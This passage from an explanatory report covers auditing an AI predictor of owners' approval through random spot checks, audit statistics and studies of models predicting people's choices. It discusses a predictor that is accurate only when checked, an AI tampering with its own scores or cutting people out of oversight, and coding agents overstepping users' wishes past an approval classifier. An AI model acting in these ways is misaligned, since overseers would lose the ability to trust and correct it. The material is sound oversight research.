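Once the list is ready, the auditor sets each item's inclusion probability. Here they are all one in 250, but an auditor can give large payments a higher chance than small refunds if the later calculation accounts for the difference. The auditor must draw the sample only after the agents have acted and the predictor has made its predictions.

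Christiano's coin satisfies this if the system flips it after making each prediction. A single draw at the end of the month also prevents anyone from learning that a change of supplier is up for review while the agents are still carrying it out.

After the draw, somebody knows which cases were chosen and could treat them differently. The auditor should freeze the predictions and the logs behind the case files before drawing. One way is to publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. Colorado's counties do this with their ballot lists and electronic vote records. In a 2011 audit in Merced County, California, which Lindeman and Stark describe, a researcher's software read images of all 7,120 ballots. The auditors posted its readings online before the draw, so anyone could check that they did not change afterwards. The firm's auditor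 can fill in the case files after the draw, as long as every fact comes from the frozen logs.

### Christiano's guarantee

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains what this timing achieves. When the predictor gives its verdict on a case, nobody has yet decided whether a person will judge that case. The later choice is random and depends on nothing that the predictor has seen or done. For any decision on the list, then, the chance that the prediction is wrong is the same whether or not the draw selects it:

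P(wrong | drawn) = P(wrong | not drawn)

Christiano calls this a formal guarantee that there can be no noticeable difference between the cases people label and the cases they don't. A predictor that does well on the first group must also do well on the second, apart from the chance differences that come with any sample. This holds however the predictor works and whether or not it is honest. Even a predictor designed to be accurate only when someone was likely to check would gain nothing, because every case would have the same one-in-250 chance of being checked.

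The guarantee fails if anyone can foresee the draw. Suppose the auditor always samples from the first week of the month, and the firm finds out and runs a slower, better version of the predictor that week. The rate of false approvals is 2% in the first week and 10% in the rest of the month. The auditor would report 2%, but if a quarter of the decisions fall in the first week, the true rate for the month is 8%. A random draw from the whole month can also be foreseen if the program that makes it uses the date as its seed, because anyone who has the program can run it in advance.

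Christiano thinks full protection is overkill in most cases and would be surprised if researchers ever really needed cryptographically secure randomness to choose training examples. That seems reasonable for a researcher whose model has no stake in the choice. But a firm under audit may benefit from foreseeing the draw, and secure randomness requires only a few dice and a short program.

The equation also covers only decisions on the list, so a random draw gives no information about the 800 missing payments. A random draw also doesn't help if the log describes a decision wrongly. If an agent records a bribe as a "goodwill payment", the predictor and the owners may both approve of it, and the spot check will count the prediction as correct. The guarantee still holds, because the undrawn cases are as misleading as the drawn ones, but the result doesn't show whether the owners would approve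 of what the agent actually did. For some of the 400, the auditor should ask the customer or supplier what happened.

A capable system might also interfere with the verdicts. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai argued that a predictor could not tamper with its score if people produced the labels independently and a simple program compared them with its answers. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the comparison happens on a physical machine that the predictor might be able to influence, and Wei Dai later revised the claim. Christiano replied that ordinary training would not push a model towards such tampering. He saw it as part of a different problem, whether training gives a model the aims its designers intended. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, he accepted that a flexible system that wanted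 to cut people out would have many opportunities. Sending the owners' verdicts to the auditor through a channel the agents cannot reach removes the most obvious opportunity.

Even when all these conditions hold, rare behaviour may not appear in the sample. If the agents make one kind of decision ten times a month, the chance that at least one of those decisions is among the 400 sampled is about 4% in a month and 38% over a year. A predictor could be wrong about every such decision and still pass the checks in most years, which matters a great deal if mistakes in these rare decisions do the most harm.

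### Dice and a published seed

If an auditor only announces that the sample was random, everyone else has to take the auditor's word for it. Election officials avoid this by letting outsiders repeat the draw. In a risk-limiting audit, people examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, and they count every ballot by hand if they don't find it.

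Under Colorado's rule, counties upload their ballot lists and, where their machines can produce them, their electronic vote records, along with the hashes, on the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at an open meeting to produce the seed, a number of at least 20 digits. A pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a seed into a long sequence of numbers, then picks the ballots. The same seed always produces the same sequence, but changing one digit produces a very different one. Officials publish the seed immediately and the list of chosen ballots by the end of the day.

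The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) gives that year's seed, 54023377576816319259, and the version of the open-source software that used it. Orange County in California also publishes its seed, and *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* directs observers to a tool for reproducing the sample. Radcliffe's *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026) reports that Texas began its first mandatory audit of this kind in November 2026 by rolling 20 dice. The dice only determine which ballots people then examine by hand, though one critic objected that a dice roll is not an audit and demanded a full hand count.

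A better objection is that someone could rig the dice. In *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, Calandrino, Halderman and Felten consider officials who roll one die for each digit of a ballot's number. If a cheat can make sure that one of the dice never shows less than five, ballots whose numbers contain only digits below five cannot be drawn and are safe to alter. Rolling the dice in public does not rule this out, because observers can miss sleight of hand. Calandrino and colleagues propose that several people each roll dice in private, bring their rolls in sealed envelopes and combine them into one seed. One honest participant is then enough to make the draw unpredictable. They also advise drawing a new seed each time, and only after the election results can no longer change.

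The firm can copy this almost exactly. At the end of the month, the auditor closes the log, numbers the decisions from 1 to 100,000 and publishes the hashes of the log and the predictions. Three owners then open their envelopes and join their digits into a seed. To get the first case number, a program appends "1" to the seed, hashes the result, treats the hash as a whole number, divides it by 100,000 and adds one to the remainder. It repeats this with "2", "3" and so on, skipping duplicates, until it has 400 case numbers.

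Anyone who knows the seed and the total can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody picked the 400 numbers by hand. They don't need to see the log, so the firm can keep its decisions confidential. To confirm that the owners saw the right decision for each number, however, they need access to the log or must trust someone who has it.

### When some of the 400 go unreviewed

Some of the chosen cases will probably get no verdict, for example because an owner is ill or refuses to judge a friend's contract, or because the log entry is empty. The auditor should record each of these cases and the reason. The order of review matters too. If the files are sorted by date and the owners run out of time after 300, the last week of the month goes unreviewed. Lindeman and Stark warn similarly about ballots sorted by precinct, and tell auditors to finish the whole batch before deciding whether to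 stop.

Owners often put off the longest and most difficult files, and leaving these out can make the predictor look better than it is. Suppose the sample contains 384 predicted approvals, and the owners judge 344 of them and object to 14. The false approval rate appears to be 14 out of 344, or 4.1%. But if the owners would have objected to nine of the 40 they skipped, the true rate for the sample is 23 out of 384, or 6%.

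As with abstentions, the auditor can set worst-case bounds by counting all 40 missing verdicts first as approvals and then as objections, which gives a range from 3.6% to 14.1%. The width of the range always equals the share of cases that are missing, here 10.4 points. With only eight missing, it would be 2.1 points. These bounds do not include sampling error, which widens the range further.

Election auditors use the pessimistic end of this range for ballots that they cannot find. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, consider a manifest that lists 22,371 ballots when as many as 24,000 may exist. The auditors draw numbers up to 24,000. If they can't find a ballot for a number, they count it as the ballot that would most weaken the case for the reported winner. Bañuelos and Stark prove that this keeps the chance of missing a wrong result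 within the stated limit, and that the auditors need only an upper limit on the total number of ballots. *MERGE* (2024), a design for voting in person at remote locations, applies the same rule to ballots that the post delays or loses.

If bank and email records suggest that the firm made at most 102,000 decisions, its auditor can draw from 102,000 numbers instead of 100,000. About eight of the 400 numbers drawn will then have no log entry, and counting them as objections adds about two points to the overall objection rate. If fewer than 2,000 decisions are missing, the result is too harsh, but the firm can fix that by keeping better records. The US food-aid programme likewise penalises states that leave too many sampled cases unfinished. A log may also have more entries than the outside records can account for. Bañuelos and Stark treat the equivalent problem in elections, a surplus of ballots,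 as a sign of possible fraud to investigate, and offer no statistical correction for it.

If the records exist but the owners haven't read them, the auditor can narrow the range by choosing ten of the 40 skipped files at random and booking time with the owners to review them. If they object to two of the ten, the best estimate is eight objections among the 40, which brings the total to 22 out of 384, or 5.7%. Ten files give only a rough estimate, but it comes from the difficult cases themselves, whereas the 4.1% was based on the assumption that they were as easy as the rest.

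## Comparing the predictions with the judgements

If the owners gave a verdict on all 400 decisions, the auditor can now open the predictions, match each one with the verdict on the same decision, and count the four possible results.

| | Owners approve | Owners disapprove | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval | 361 | 23 | 384 |
| Predicted disapproval | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Total | 366 | 34 | 400 |

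The auditor drew one decision in 250, so the 23 false approvals represent about 5,750 decisions in the month that the predictor passed and the owners would reject. The owners' verdicts are treated as correct here, although some of the 23 objections may be slips.

### Real approval against predicted approval

The owners approved of 366 of the 400 sampled decisions, or 91.5%, while the predictor's figure was 96%. The difference of 4.5 percentage points comes from 23 false approvals, partly offset by five false disapprovals. Over the whole month, this means the agents made about 8,500 decisions that the owners object to, rather than the 4,000 that the predictor's figure implied.

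A predictor with fixed error rates can overstate approval at one firm and understate it at another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw approval rate from an imperfect model is too high when the true rate is below a threshold and too low when it is above. The firm's predictor passes 68% of the decisions that the owners object to and flags 1.4% of those they approve of, which puts the threshold at 98%. It will therefore overstate approval if the owners approve of less than 98% of what the agents do.

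### Why 93% agreement is unimpressive

The prediction matched the verdict in 361 + 11 = 372 of the 400 cases, or 93%. A program that always answered yes would have matched 366, or 91.5%. The predictor was right and the program wrong on 11 cases, and the reverse happened on five. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The 400 verdicts therefore don't show that the predictor agrees with the owners more often than the program does.

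Yet the predictor's flags are clearly informative, since the owners objected to 69% of the decisions it flagged and only 6% of those it passed. The overall agreement rate obscures this because easy approvals dominate it. On the permission requests that Anthropic studied, a predictor that always predicted approval would match users' decisions 97% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a common attempt to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept their own approval rate but handed out verdicts at random. In the firm, both would say yes in 0.96 × 0.915 = 87.8% of cases and both would say no in 0.04 × 0.085 = 0.3%, so chance agreement is 88.2%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the predictor achieves:

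κ = (0.930 − 0.882) / (1 − 0.882) = 0.41

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the program that always predicts approval gets 0. With 400 cases, a rough 95% interval for the firm's kappa runs from 0.23 to 0.58.

Kappa falls further below raw agreement when the verdicts are more lopsided. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 language models with human judges on several sets of paired chatbot answers. On RewardBench, where the better answer was equally likely to come first or second, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human choice 95.6% of the time and had a kappa of 0.90. The firm's predictor has nearly the same agreement but less than half the kappa. On MT-Bench, agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every model. Ties probably explain much of that gap, because the agreement figures leave them out. With two equally common answers, 85%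 agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, but the best models got only about 0.5.

Kappa can also mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose the agents improve and the owners object to only 1% of decisions next month, while the predictor still catches a third of the objections and wrongly flags 1.4% of the good decisions. Agreement rises from 93% to 98%, but kappa falls from 0.41 to 0.23, although the predictor is just as good at telling the two kinds of decision apart. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls this the kappa paradox, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case where two observers agree on most items and kappa is negative. An auditor who reports kappa should therefore print the four counts beside it, and should not compare kappas between months or firms with very different approval rates.

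The predictor's raw approval rate can be misleading even when kappa is high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates comparisons between groups based on a model's uncorrected yes-or-no verdicts. In one case with a kappa of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect", about 37% of the comparisons showed a difference that did not exist, when the intended rate was 5%. A model can agree with people on nearly every item but err in the same direction whenever it disagrees, which biases its raw approval rate.

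### False approvals and missed objections

Two other figures from the same counts are more useful to the owners. When the predictor passes a decision, the chance that the owners would object to it is 23 in 384, or 6%. An owner can use this figure to judge how far to trust a pass. When the owners object to a decision, the chance that the predictor flagged it is 11 in 34, or 32%. This figure matters to an owner who relies on the predictor to catch objectionable decisions, and it is bad, because the predictor misses about two in three of them.

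A program can have a low false approval rate and still catch few objections. One that always predicts approval would have a false approval rate of 8.5%, not much worse than the predictor's 6%, but it would catch no objections. When the owners object to few decisions, almost any predictor will have a low false approval rate.

Auditors choosing between two predictors often want a single number to compare. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy, which averages the share of each class that a model gets right. In their example, 83 of 1,000 chatbot responses broke a rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B has the higher ordinary accuracy, 90% against 85%, but a judge that never reported a violation would score higher than both, at 91.7%. Judge A has the higher balanced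 accuracy, 81% against 75%, and the judge that never reported a violation would score 50%.

The firm's predictor gets 98.6% of the approvals and 32.4% of the disapprovals right, so its balanced accuracy is 65%. Collot and colleagues prefer this measure partly because it determines how much of a real change shows up in a model's predictions. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives Youden's J, which is 0.31 here, so predicted approval changes by 0.31 times as much as real approval. If the owners' disapproval rate doubled from 8.5% to 17% and the predictor's error rates stayed the same, the predicted disapproval rate would rise only from 4% to 6.6%.

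Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to a 10-point loss in either class. That suits a researcher ranking chatbots, but an owner may accept a hundred unnecessary warnings about refunds to learn of one ruinous contract. In that case the auditor should report the share of each class that was predicted correctly, so the owner can decide how much weight to give each.

### How wide the intervals are

Because these percentages come from a sample, the table gives an exact 95% interval for each, calculated by a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

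| Question | Count | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of decisions do the owners approve of? | 366 of 400 | 91.5% | 88.3–94.0% |
| How often do prediction and verdict match? | 372 of 400 | 93.0% | 90.0–95.3% |
| When the predictor says yes, how often do the owners object? | 23 of 384 | 6.0% | 3.8–8.9% |
| When the predictor says no, how often do the owners approve? | 5 of 16 | 31% | 11–59% |
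| When the owners object, how often did the predictor say no? | 11 of 34 | 32% | 17–51% |

The interval for real approval excludes the predicted 96%, so chance in the sampling is unlikely to explain the gap between the two. The estimate in the last row is far less certain. The predictor may catch half of the decisions that owners object to or only one in six, and an owner might well keep a predictor that catches half but scrap one that catches one in six. The auditor reviewed 400 cases, but this estimate depends on only the 34 objections. Splitting them into groups, for instance pricing, refunds, stock and complaints, would leave eight or nine in each, too few for the estimates to be of much use.

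The exact method finds the interval of true rates that could plausibly have produced the count. The lower limit is 17.4%, because a predictor that caught 17.4% of objections would catch 11 or more out of 34 only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 50.5%, because at that rate it would catch 11 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works well for proportions near the middle in large samples and badly elsewhere. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated evaluations of language models. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, implying no uncertainty. Arawjo ran a harsher test, with samples of 15 to 100 and true rates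 as extreme as 2% and 98%. The familiar formula's intervals contained the true rate 83% of the time on average and 17% in the worst case, while the exact method's rate never fell below 95%.

Both papers nevertheless recommend a third method, the Wilson interval, because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. In Arawjo's simulations, Wilson intervals were about 9% narrower and contained the true value 95.3% of the time on average, but only 91% in the worst case. For 11 of 34, the Wilson interval is 19–49%, so the choice of method hardly matters here. Still, an auditor whose figures may lead people to keep using a bad predictor has some reason to prefer the exact method, because its coverage never falls below the stated level.

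All of these methods assume that the auditor drew the decisions one at a time. If the auditor instead drew 40 customers and reviewed ten decisions about each, the cases for each customer would tend to succeed or fail together, and the intervals would be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about test questions that share a passage of text.

### When the owners object to nothing

Suppose the owners had approved of all 384 decisions that the predictor passed. The estimated false approval rate would be zero, but the true rate could be higher. If it were *p*, the chance of drawing 384 decisions with no false approvals would be (1 − *p*)³⁸⁴. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/384, or 0.8%. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After *n* cases with no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure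 rate is at most 3/*n*. In the firm, even this result would be consistent with up to 750 false approvals a month.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that the same reasoning works for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule is only an approximation, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* reserves it for samples of more than 30. If the sample contains 12 changes of supplier and the owners object to none of them, the exact limit is 22%, while the rule gives 25%. With either limit, the owners could still object to one in five changes of supplier. The rule also assumes that the owners read carefully enough to notice a bad decision.

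### Predictors that give probabilities

The predictions so far have been yes or no. If the predictor instead gives a probability of approval, the auditor can also check its calibration, meaning whether, for example, the owners approve of about 90% of the decisions given a 90% probability. The usual method is to sort the decisions into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share the owners approved. Suppose the 400 decisions fall into four bins, and each earlier prediction was yes if the probability was above 50% and no otherwise.

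| Predicted probability | Decisions | Average prediction | Owners approve | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 16 | 30% | 5 | 31% |
| 50–80% | 24 | 70% | 17 | 71% |
| 80–95% | 60 | 90% | 51 | 85% |
| Above 95% | 300 | 99% | 293 | 97.7% |

Plotting the last column against the third gives a reliability diagram. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gaps between the two columns, with each bin weighted by its number of decisions. Here it is just under 2 percentage points.

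The probabilities contain more information than the yes-or-no answers. They average 93% over the 400 decisions, much closer to the real approval rate of 91.5% than the 96% from counting every probability above one half as a yes. The auditor can also move the cut-off. Flagging everything below 80% would catch 18 of the 34 objections instead of 11, but would also produce 22 false disapprovals. Flagging everything below 95% would catch 27, but the owners would have approved of 73 of the 100 flagged decisions.

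A predictor that gave every decision a 91.5% chance of approval would be perfectly calibrated on this sample, but it wouldn't help the owners identify which decisions to worry about. The Brier score depends on calibration and also on how well a predictor separates good decisions from bad ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with approval counted as 1 and disapproval as 0, so lower scores are better. If each decision is given its bin's average probability, the predictor scores 0.058, while the constant 91.5% scores 0.078. Most of the predictor's penalty comes from a few confident mistakes. Seven objections in the top bin add more to its score than all 293 approvals there.

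A model that is right more often does not necessarily give better probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models four-option questions and how likely their answers were to be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score. The way the auditor obtains the probability also matters. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two methods on 490 pairs of answers. Asking a model to state a probability gave an average error of 12 points per bin, compared with 27 for using the probability the model assigned to the next word of its output. The highest stated probabilities were still overconfident, averaging 88% when the real rate was 76%.

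An overconfidence of 12 points would be easy to see in the firm's top bin, but smaller errors there are much harder to detect. They also matter more, because the bin covers 75,000 decisions a month that nobody is likely to look at again. The predicted objection rate of 1% implied three objections among the bin's 300 sampled cases, and the owners made seven. The exact interval for the true rate is 0.9–4.7%, so the month's decisions could include 750 bad ones, as predicted, or as many as about 3,500.

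If the owners only care about how high the objection rate could be, the auditor can calculate a one-sided upper limit, as *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes for model judges whose confidence is above a chosen cut-off. With seven objections in 300, the rate is at most 4.3% with 95% confidence. The auditor has to choose the cut-off before seeing the verdicts, because trying several and keeping the best would make the limit too low.

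Those 300 decisions would be too few to check a prediction of 99.9% approval. Even if the owners objected to none of them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the objection rate at 1%, ten times the predicted rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 approvals in a row. The observed shares in the smaller bins are imprecise. With 24 decisions in the second bin, chance alone will often shift the share by nine points, so the close match there is partly luck.

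### When the owners see only the flagged decisions

If the owners reviewed only the predicted rejections, they would never see the false approvals, of which there are about 5,750 in the full month. They would review 4,000 cases, ten times as many as in the spot check, and object to about 2,750 of them.

The owners would also conclude that the predictor is too strict, when it is actually too lenient, because the only mistakes they could find would be the 1,250 flagged decisions that they approve of. If they counted those 1,250 as approved and trusted the predictor on the rest, they would put the firm's approval rate at 97.3%, which is further from 91.5% than the original 96%. Retraining the predictor on these verdicts could then make it flag fewer decisions.

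Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking mainly the positive results makes a test look better than it is at finding disease and worse than it is at clearing healthy people.

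Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that, for each test result, the method uses the disease rate among patients who had the definitive test to estimate the number of cases among those who did not. In Cronin and Vickers's example, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers, which implies about 67 among all 100. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, and the five cancers found imply 50 among all 400. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. After the correction, the estimate is 67 of 117, or 57%.

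The owners could do the same if they reviewed all 4,000 flagged decisions and a random 384 of the others. With 23 objections among the 384, the uncorrected share caught would be 2,750 out of 2,773, or 99%. The correction scales the 23 up to the 96,000 decisions they represent:

2,750 / (2,750 + 96,000 × 23/384) = 2,750 / 8,500 = 32%

This correction works only if nothing apart from the prediction affects which decisions the owners see. If customers' complaints brought some of the unflagged cases to the owners' attention, those cases would be worse than average and the correction would exaggerate the number of missed objections. It also needs the same judge for flagged and unflagged cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test seems more accurate than it is if doctors check its positive results with a better method than its negative ones. A firm that sent flagged cases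 to the owners and had a junior manager check the rest could make the same mistake.

Reviewing a handful of unflagged decisions is not enough either. Cronin and Vickers discuss a published study that reported, after correction, that a test for human papillomavirus caught 100% of cases. The researchers had found no missed cases among the patients they checked, but finding one would have cut the figure to 70%. If the firm's owners reviewed 40 unflagged decisions instead of 384, one objection would put the share caught at 53% and two would put it at 36%. About one time in twelve, they would object to none of the 40, and the corrected figure would be 100%.

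## How well models have predicted real people's approval

The invented firm's predictor identifies only a third of the decisions its owners object to. Several research groups have tested real predictors against particular people's judgements, though mostly on simpler questions than a firm's agents face.

### Permission to share data

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, come closest to testing an endorsement predictor. They asked 205 Americans to imagine they were training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, each person decided whether the assistant could pass particular data, such as a passport or a list of favourite films, to a particular tool. They could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only. A language model then predicted each person's answers from their other answers, their description of themselves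 and the choices of people with similar habits.

The model correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 answers from 181 people. The test included only "always" and "never" answers, and 5,244 of them were "always", so predicting "always" every time would have been right 69% of the time. The model correctly predicted 85% of the refusals, and when it predicted permission, the person refused only 7% of the time.

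When the model had none of the person's past answers, its accuracy fell to 66.9%, slightly below that of the program that always said yes. It still caught 69% of refusals, but it wrongly refused a third of what people would have allowed. Giving it past answers from one to four scenarios raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy on the 25.9% of requests where the model was most confident. Accuracy on the rest works out to about 82%. An assistant that acted alone only when it was this confident would still have to ask for approval on roughly three-quarters of requests.

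The average also hides large differences between people. The model predicted every decision correctly for 13% of users, but averaged only 70% accuracy for the fifth of users it predicted worst. For one person, who shared data freely in some areas of life and refused in others, it was right 49% of the time. Accuracy also varied by type of data, from no mistakes about fitness goals to only 59% accuracy about payment details. An auditor with three owners should therefore calculate each owner's error rate and look separately at the decisions that could do the most damage.

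The 85% is probably too high for permission decisions in general. More than half the time, people gave a one-off yes or no, perhaps because they were less sure about those cases, and the 85% excludes all of these answers. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and the whole session took about 18 minutes, which left little time for anyone to change their mind. A correct prediction also doesn't mean that the person chose well. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time, so a model trained on such answers learns to predict uninformed approval.

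Accuracy would also mean something different at the firm, where the owners object to 8.5% of decisions, compared with a 31% refusal rate in the study. With the same error rates, the permission model would catch about 7,200 of the month's 8,500 objectionable decisions, far more than the firm's own predictor catches. But it would also flag about 13,500 decisions that the owners approve of. Its overall agreement with the owners would be 85%, lower than the 91.5% a program could get by always predicting approval.

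### Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a model that decides whether the company's programming agent may act without asking the user. In Anthropic's evaluation, the model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

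The 17% miss rate is about nine dangerous actions out of 52, with an exact 95% interval of 8% to 30%. The interval for the 0.4% is much narrower, 0.3–0.5%, because ordinary actions are easy to collect by the thousand. Real cases of overreach are scarce because the agent has to attempt something dangerous and somebody has to notice.

The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they were not a random sample either. They excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and if the approver tends to overlook the same things as people, it misses more than 17%. In Anthropic's later study of approval fatigue, the approver missed 11% of the planted commands, which is within the interval, but those commands were plainly dangerous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that outside researchers gave the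 agent deliberately vague requests and found that the approver missed 81% of 142 dangerous actions, though a language model, with some human checking, labelled which actions were dangerous.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the approver would take this as permission to overwrite the code's history. So the approver was better at recognising a destructive command than at predicting whether the user would approve.

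### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model given a large amount of information about one person to predict how that person would answer new questions. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises the results. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, twins given both interviews and survey answers matched people's answers 86% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Twins given only demographic facts reached 74%. In economic games, the interviewed people's twins reached only 66%.

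In 2025, Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of answers from 2,058 people to more than 500 questions each. Their digital twins of these people were 71.7% accurate. That is about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, which implies that people did so about 82% of the time.

These figures are high partly because of how researchers score the answers. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 83%, so even random answers can score well. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured how much the personal information adds. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from sharing news to applying for jobs, and 1,784 people took part. The table gives the average accuracy of the predictions and their average correlation with people's real answers.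 The researchers could calculate accuracy only for the 161 of 164 outcomes that had a fixed range of answers. The correlation shows how well the predictions followed the differences between people, where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
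| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers without a model | 62.9% | 0.001 |

People had spent nearly two and a half hours on those 500 questions, but their answers improved accuracy by only 1.4 points over a model given no information about the people.

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. A model that used only the popularity of each opinion could do well on the first measure, because most people agree with certain statements and disagree with certain others, but it would score close to zero on the second.

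Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained better results with a German household survey. Their models received up to about 900 answers from each of 500 people and predicted 183 others. Among 60 combinations of model and method, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation across people was 0.59. Picking the best of 60 slightly inflates these figures, but that cannot explain a correlation three times as high as Peng's. A likelier reason is that the predicted questions came from the same survey as the answers the models were given, and some were probably on similar topics, whereas Peng's participants faced new topics. A predictor given hundreds of the owners' verdicts on refunds may therefore do well on the next refund but much worse on the firm's first lawsuit.

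### Matching averages without knowing who differs

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, re-analysed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. Each compares people's answers under two conditions, such as two wordings of the same question. The researchers first checked whether the twins' average answer changed between conditions by as much as the people's did. They then checked whether the twins could predict who would answer higher or lower than others in the same condition. For this they subtracted the condition's average from every answer and correlated what was left:

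ρ = Corr(*Y* − average *Y* in the condition, *Ŷ* − average *Ŷ* in the condition)

Here *Y* is the person's answer and *Ŷ* is the twin's.

The median of the 12 correlations was 0.028, and ten were below 0.10. One experiment was about framing, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same options as gains instead of losses. Framing changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, but the correlation within conditions was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' average moved in the wrong direction.

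Twins can match an average in this way because the average doesn't depend on who gave which answer. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people who read the same wording would leave the averages unchanged, even though each person would then be paired with a prediction made for someone else. A language model can learn from its training data that framing affects people in general without learning which people it affects most.

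The same thing can happen with the firm's decisions. Suppose the owners object to 5% of refunds and 20% of price rises, and a predictor flags exactly those shares but picks the decisions at random within each type. Its predicted approval rates would match the real ones, both overall and for each type. Of 1,000 price rises, the owners would object to 200 and the predictor would flag 200, but on average only 40 of those it flagged would be ones the owners objected to. About 160 objectionable price rises would go through, and about 160 acceptable ones would be held up. An owner could use this predictor to estimate how often the firm does things they dislike, but not to decide which price rises to stop.

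The correlations in Wang and colleagues' study measure how well a model distinguishes one person from another, but a firm with a single owner needs a model to distinguish the decisions that owner would approve from those they wouldn't. A model with no information about how this owner differs from others could still predict an objection to a refund of ten times the purchase price, because nearly any owner would object. The weak correlations are therefore a bad sign mainly for decisions on which sensible owners disagree.

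The Twin-2K-500 twins also ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and many of the tasks had little to do with the participants' profiles. So Wang and colleagues tried six models, some of them newer, on a survey of what American Democrats and Republicans think of each other, where knowing someone's party should help. GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation, 0.22, while Qwen3.8 came closest to the human averages. Fuller profiles helped some models and made others worse. People's inconsistency must account for part of the shortfall, because a twin can't predict a person's slips, but self-agreement of around 82% would still allow correlations far above 0.22.

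### Written instructions or past choices

The owners could tell a predictor what they want in writing, or let it learn from their earlier verdicts. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods using lotteries for real money. First, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted which lotteries that person would choose from 13 new pairs. The participants made these new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use them to grade the agents.

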